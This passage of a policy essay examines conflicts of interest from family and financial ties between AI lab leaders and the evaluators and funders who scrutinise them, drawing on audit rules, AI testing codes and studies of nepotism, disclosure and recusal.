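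The impartiality rule would clearly cover Cotra's conflict, because her husband, Christiano, is a director of OpenAI's parent and a test of OpenAI's models is a matter with a specific party. Her position is closer to the jet-engine example than to the human resources example, since Christiano's committee oversees the safety of the models under test. She would stay out of the test unless METR's leaders decided in advance that they needed her.

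Audit rules would lead to a similar result, and METR could still test OpenAI. A director counts as a key post, and the SEC's definition of a client includes a parent organisation that controls it. METR would therefore have to keep Cotra off the OpenAI team, out of its technical consultations and out of the management above it. It could then keep OpenAI as a client, because an ordinary employee who does none of those things is not a covered person. Auditing has the strictest rules of these professions, but they would require less of METR than of a funder whose chief executive had the same tie.

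### What rules for AI testing cover

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter generally commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. The qualifications it lists are expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential material, and none concerns an evaluator's relatives. A company may go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable.

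SB 53, California's September 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators took part. It does not define independence or mention evaluators' spouses or siblings. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has no known rule on these relatives either.

Voluntary guidance has concentrated on methods and access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading labs, lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment, along with extra expertise and more confidence in safety claims. This kind of independence concerns how an assessor reaches a result, so an evaluator married to a director of the company being assessed could still have it in full.

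Governments have begun to write guidance too. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued advice for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network considers these evaluators crucial to public trust in AI and wants methods that all its members recognise. It is unclear whether this guidance or the Forum's covers relatives.

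A future standard could adapt an auditing rule by barring anyone whose spouse, parent, child or sibling is a director or senior executive of a lab from testing that lab's models or managing the people who test them. An evaluator could apply this rule without asking staff about their relatives' savings.

### Whether audit rules suit such a small field

The main objection to borrowing auditing's conflict-of-interest rules is that AI testing lacks the conditions that make them workable. The SEC recognises only accountants in good standing with their licensing authority, so an accountant who hides a conflict can lose the right to practise, but model testers are not licensed. Large accounting firms can also replace an auditor fairly easily, whereas only a few people may know how to test a model for a particular danger. If evaluators excluded everyone with a relative at a lab, the remaining staff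 might be impartial but worse at finding problems. The EU code makes an exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

However, evaluators seldom have to exclude anyone from the field. If a hypothetical evaluator has 40 technical staff who divide their time equally among five labs, moving one person off one lab's models reassigns a fifth of her time, or 0.5% of the staff's total. Refusing to test that lab would give up 20% of the work. These figures understate the loss when she is the only specialist, but the evaluator could then let her contribute and have a second expert check her conclusions, much as the tax agency lets its official finish the audit because others will review it.

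Having a second person review the work of an employee with a conflict of interest is a weaker safeguard than reassigning her. The reviewer can check the tests she ran more easily than he can notice the ones she didn't think to run, and he is little use if she manages him. Reviewing also takes up the time of someone whose skills may be as scarce as hers. These drawbacks are modest for an ordinary employee but much greater for the head of an organisation.

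The lack of a licence makes the SEC's penalties harder to copy than its definitions. METR or Coefficient Giving could adopt a list of covered relatives and posts now and enforce it through employment contracts. Medical research works roughly this way. Researchers need no special licence to run a laboratory study, but their university, under pressure from its funder, makes them report a spouse's shares. AI safety funders could likewise require the evaluators they support to have a policy on relatives, if the funders were willing to publish one for their own chief executives.

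## Whether family ties bias judgment, and whether disclosure or recusal helps

Reviewers and auditors often favour people they are connected to, according to research on Swedish fellowships, American health grants and Chinese company accounts. The measured effects are usually modest, and people with connections may also know more about what they are judging. Most of this research concerns colleagues, former classmates and scientists who cite each other, so applying it to spouses takes some guesswork. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than people tend to expect, and recusal may leave part of the bias in place.

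### The bonus for knowing a committee member

In 1995, 114 young scientists applied for 20 fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council refused to release its reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were official documents. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, used the scores to investigate why so few women won fellowships. They found a bias against women and a bonus of about the same size for applicants affiliated with a committee member.

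Five reviewers gave each applicant marks from 0 to 4 for scientific competence, relevance and method. Wennerås and Wold compared the competence marks with each applicant's publication record, allowing for sex, field, nationality and several other factors. The roughly 14 applicants with a link to a committee member received 0.22 points more for competence than unconnected applicants of the same sex with equally strong records. The average mark was about 2.3 and the council multiplied the three marks together, so the bonus raised an applicant's final score by nearly a tenth if the other marks stayed the same.

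An unconnected applicant could make up the difference with roughly three extra papers in Nature or Science. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few connected people, and the true figure could easily have been less than half as large or 50% larger.

Connected applicants also had better publication records on average, so they had earned some of their success, but the bonus was in addition to what those records explained. The committees may have known of real strengths that a publication record misses, such as skill in the laboratory, and that explanation for the bonus is harder to rule out.

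Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis in 2008. The disadvantage for women had disappeared and men now did slightly worse, but applicants with a declared tie still received a bonus of about 15%. The Swedish Research Council, the older council's successor, responded in the medical journal Läkartidningen that ties and high scores could occur together without nepotism, and that only further studies could establish the cause. It also rejected Sandström and Hällsten's proposal to put non-researchers in charge of the process, because it wanted established scientists to judge science.

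### When a biased expert is still the best judge

The council's objection raises the possibility that excluding connected reviewers could do more harm than their bias does, if they know more than other reviewers. In the working paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) tried to measure the effects of both expertise and bias using 93,558 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

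Li treated a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so simply comparing connected and unconnected applicants would have confused connections with merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Li judged the quality of an application by how often other scientists later cited the research it proposed. Li could do this even for rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the work and published it anyway.

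On average, an applicant had a 21.4% chance of funding. Each additional connected permanent reviewer raised that chance by 0.7 percentage points, of which Li attributed about 0.5 to bias. But a committee with such a reviewer was over 50% more responsive to an application's quality, so the connection could hurt weak applicants in the reviewer's own field. Li estimated that if the committees had ignored these connections, the research they funded would have drawn 2% to 3% fewer citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

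An invented example shows this trade-off. A committee is considering three applications, worth 16, 9 and 4 to the public. For each one, it can either fund the application or spend the same money on a reliable alternative worth 10. An outsider who can't tell the applications apart values each at the average, just under 10, and rejects them all. An expert knows their true values but wants her own field to win, so she adds something to each value.

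| Whose advice the committee follows | Applications funded | Total value, including alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can't tell them apart | None | 30 |
| Unbiased expert | 16 | 36 |
| Expert who adds 2 to each | 16 and 9 | 35 |
| Expert who adds 7 to each | All three | 29 |

The committee loses 1 from a slight bias and 6 from ignorance. A strong bias is worse than ignorance because the expert recommends everything, so her advice carries no information. In Li's mathematical model, a committee ignores a reviewer it knows to be this biased.

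Citing someone's papers probably creates a bias closer to 2, while being married to the applicant could easily create one closer to 7. The NIH kept reviewers away from applications by their co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so Li measured only the effect of the weaker ties that remained. The results are a good reason for Open Philanthropy to let its investigators assess people from their own school of thought, but not to let anyone assess a spouse, especially since a funder can ask the spouse for information without letting her decide.

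Citations also miss some of the harm, because a study of applications cannot count people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a "clubby" field may discourage students from minorities or remote institutions from applying.

Reviewers sometimes judge work close to their own field more harshly. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 pairings. Evaluators gave lower marks to proposals closer to their own expertise, according to *Evaluating New Ideas* (2014), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper. They may have spotted more flaws, or seen the applicants as rivals. Random assignment makes this strong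 evidence about shared expertise, but it doesn't show how personal loyalty affects judgment.

### Auditors who went to the same university as their clients

Auditors are more like model testers than grant reviewers are, because auditors and testers both examine an organisation that would prefer a good result. In *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) found that auditors in China who had attended the same university as an executive of the company they audited were more likely to issue a favourable opinion, especially when the company was in financial trouble.

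The same companies were also more likely to revise their reported earnings downwards later, which suggests that connected auditors had accepted inflated figures, rather than understood the company better and rightly expected it to recover. Wang, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter for financial reporting*, found a similar pattern among Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019. Companies did more to manage their reported earnings when an auditor and an executive director had attended the same university.

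Personal connections might also improve audits. AB magazine, an accountancy publication, describes a study of American companies which suggests that audits could be better when the lead auditor and the finance chief have surnames of similar origin, perhaps because a shared background makes it easier to talk frankly. *Guanxi and Auditing*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, explains that social ties could improve an audit by helping information flow, or weaken it by making the auditor less careful. The Chinese results seem more relevant to AI testing, because people who share a university are more likely to know each other than people whose surnames come from the same country, though many of the alumni may never have met.

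Family ties are harder to study than alumni ties, because companies don't routinely publish who is related to whom. *The Effect of Family Ties Between Director-Owners and Auditors on Audit Quality*, a dissertation on companies listed in Kuwait from 2000 to 2012, relies on a sample assembled by hand from financial reports.

Bias from marriage is even harder to study, partly because rules often keep people from judging their spouses. American auditors may not audit a company that their husband or wife runs, and NIH reviewers step aside from a spouse's application, so researchers mostly observe the weaker ties that the rules allow. None of the findings above isolates married couples. Marriage probably biases people more than a shared university does, since couples usually share money and a home, but the research doesn't show how much more.

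### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to help because people who know about an adviser's conflict of interest can discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain describes in detail in his doctoral dissertation.

They divided 147 students into advisers and guessers. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The guessers read the advice, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed. Guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but the others earned more when it was too high. Some of the guessers advised by this second group saw a note in large bold type explaining how their adviser was paid.

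The coins in the six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

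Disclosure made the advice worse, adding $4 to an already inflated figure. The guessers discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the increase. Their errors grew significantly, while the fall in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses towards the correct figure. Individual guesses varied widely, so the errors were larger. Cain recognised this weakness and ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses. Each guesser kept the same adviser for four rounds, and the advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure still affected people's earnings in a similar way.

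Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating because they have warned the listener, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also expect the listener to discount their advice, so they exaggerate more to compensate.

Listeners struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers shifted towards the figure even when the experimenters warned them that someone had chosen it to mislead them.

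### When disclosure works better

Later experiments have given mixed results. A direct replication of the house-price experiment again found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but another experiment on financial advice found no moral licensing and no harm to the client.

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave investors in their experiment more power over advisers. Investors could decline to invest, which left the adviser with no bonus, and some could also pay to punish an adviser for bad advice. Disclosure alone did not make the advisers more biased, but it didn't improve their advice much either. When investors could also punish advisers, disclosure reduced the bias markedly.

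The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that volunteers playing financial advisers tended to become more biased after disclosing a conflict, while those playing medical advisers tended to become less biased. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias. Sah thinks disclosure reminds people what others expect of them in their role.

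Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the encouraging experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to catch. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for instance, punishment always worked once an investor had paid for it. Real advisers usually believe what they say, and bad results often have innocent causes. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is strong for AI safety, because nobody can check the true value of a grant to an evaluator the way they can count the coins in a jar.

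Open Philanthropy's internal disclosures fall between these experiments. The colleagues who approve grants can reject one, and they work with the investigator for years, so she has a reputation to protect. But they will rarely find out that a particular recommendation was wrong, so they have little chance to hold it against her.

Cain and Banker describe research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide privately. Karnofsky's habit of opening meetings by mentioning his conflict may create the same pressure, since a nonprofit hoping for a grant could hardly tell him that it would therefore take his advice less seriously. Sending the information in writing beforehand would have let people decide privately how much weight to give his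 advice.

Cain and Banker's most practical worry is that organisations may disclose a conflict instead of removing it. But disclosure also lets outsiders, such as rivals or reporters, learn about a marriage and ask the organisation for a recusal, a benefit that none of these experiments measured.

### When the connected person steps aside

The Swedish fellowships are also the most useful evidence on recusal. The Medical Research Council did not let reviewers score applicants they were affiliated with, so the bonus that Wennerås and Wold found came entirely from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these supposedly neutral reviewers had raised their scores for a colleague's associates.

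If so, recusal removed the reviewer with the most at stake from the scoring but left the decision with people who liked that reviewer or expected similar favours in return. Recusal may still have helped, because the bonus might have been larger if the connected reviewers had voted too, but Wennerås and Wold had no committees without the recusal rule to compare. If the connected applicants were better, as the council's successor suggested was possible, the bonus is not evidence either way about whether recusal works.

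The fellowship reviewers were colleagues of roughly equal standing. If loyalty to a recused colleague affected their decisions, loyalty to a recused chief executive should affect her staff's decisions at least as much. This is an inference, since none of these studies examined a recused leader who still ran the organisation.

Better governance may reduce the problem. An article from CUHK describes research on social ties between auditors and the directors who oversee the audit on their clients' audit committees. Such ties did less damage in companies with better governance. A funder could similarly send the decision to someone the conflicted leader does not manage, as the Long-Term Future Fund planned to do when one of its chairs had a conflict.

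### What the public record on AI can show

None of the research above covers AI safety grants or tests of AI models. To repeat the Swedish analysis at a funder such as Coefficient Giving, a researcher would need the assessments of successful and rejected applicants, a list of the staff's personal ties, and an independent measure of merit. Funders keep most of the assessments and lists of ties private, and American foundations are not subject to an equivalent of the Swedish law that opened the council's files.

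Merit would be the hardest thing to measure. Later citations are a reasonable measure for medical research, but the best AI safety grant might prevent an accident without anyone knowing. The known marriages also involve few decisions, and Wennerås and Wold got only a rough estimate even with 14 connected applicants.

Outsiders therefore look for revealing examples. METR, where Cotra works, published criticism of OpenAI's monitoring weeks after her husband joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is good evidence that a marriage is not enough to silence an evaluator, but it does not rule out a milder bias.

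Suppose an evaluator finds ten problems at each of two labs. It publishes nine at the lab where it has no ties and six at the lab where the husband of one of the evaluator's staff is a director. Readers see six serious criticisms of the connected lab and reasonably conclude that the evaluator is tough on it. To see that it had been lenient, they would need to know that it left out four problems there and only one at the other lab.

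The choice of tests can have the same effect even if no one suppresses a result. A tester who never runs the experiment most likely to embarrass a lab will have no result from it to report, and may sincerely think another experiment mattered more.

Evaluators rely on labs for access to unreleased models, so they have a reason to be tactful with every lab, whether or not they have family ties to it. A mild report on a lab with such ties may therefore reflect worry about losing access rather than family bias, or the lab may be safer than its rivals. Harsh reports are ambiguous too, because an evaluator anxious to look independent may criticize too much.

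An evaluator could produce better evidence itself. It could give a few trusted outsiders its unpublished findings and records of the tests it had considered, and ask whether it had treated connected and unconnected labs alike. The outsiders would have to keep the labs' secrets, but they could publish their conclusion.

### Why the ties could matter

A family tie can do harm even when everyone involved is honest. Cain and Banker argue that most bias is unintentional and that it is more likely when the right answer is unclear, because people can then sincerely believe whatever suits them. The right answer is unclear in much of AI safety. Reasonable people disagree about how dangerous current models are, and about whether a campaign to pause AI development deserves money.

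Small biases can also matter more than their average size suggests. Li found that connections had a larger effect on whether an application won funding than on its score, and thought reviewers might act on a preference mainly when it could decide the outcome. A reviewer who was slightly generous only in close cases would look fair most of the time.

Concentrated power in AI safety makes this worse. A Swedish applicant faced five reviewers on one of 11 committees, whereas Karnofsky alone oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI grants for about two years while his wife was president of Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the funder has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". An applicant the funder turns down therefore has few other sources of funding.

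Marriage may also make it harder to change one's mind. A funder who shares a lab's outlook can lose faith in the lab and start funding its critics. If his wife runs the lab, the same change of mind could threaten his marriage and most of his household's wealth. So even if shared beliefs explain why a couple first agreed, the marriage could help explain why they still agree after the evidence has changed.

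### Why shared beliefs and money could matter more

Many of these people would probably have made the same decisions even if none of them had married each other. They read the same arguments, worked in the same few organisations and often took AI risk seriously years before most other people did.

These connections extend well beyond a few couples. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky has written that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

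Such donations could influence even an organisation with no married couples in it. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but Transformer found that the research group Epoch AI accepts money from large AI labs. Three other nonprofits in the field, including the Center for AI Safety, had no published policy on donations from the labs' staff. One online commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

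These influences are often impossible to tell apart in a single decision. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also have refused, if it thought that campaigning for a pause was unrealistic or likely to backfire.

Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic, though, comes through his wife, so money and marriage are not competing explanations in his case. The argument about money is weaker for Cotra and Christiano.

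If shared beliefs matter most, recusal would achieve little, because the colleague who takes over the decision probably holds the same views. Funders and evaluators with different outlooks would help more, and Coefficient Giving has publicly asked other donors to enter the field and "correct our blind spots".

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, discussed its independence in September 2026. Smith raised the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected the label and said he did not think Coefficient had "the same personal stakes" in those arguments as others did. He said Coefficient compared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which worked on many of the same problems and had hired one of his colleagues. He described Anthropic's donors as individuals whose plans he could not predict.

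Berger has a reasonable case. Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he has no known family tie to a lab. But Smith asked about a rivalry between two companies, and being on good terms with both does not show that a funder would pay for work that hurts them both. The published interview does not mention Karnofsky's marriage. Grants to groups that want to restrict Anthropic would be more convincing than a denial, especially if Coefficient kept making them after Anthropic's employees became major donors.
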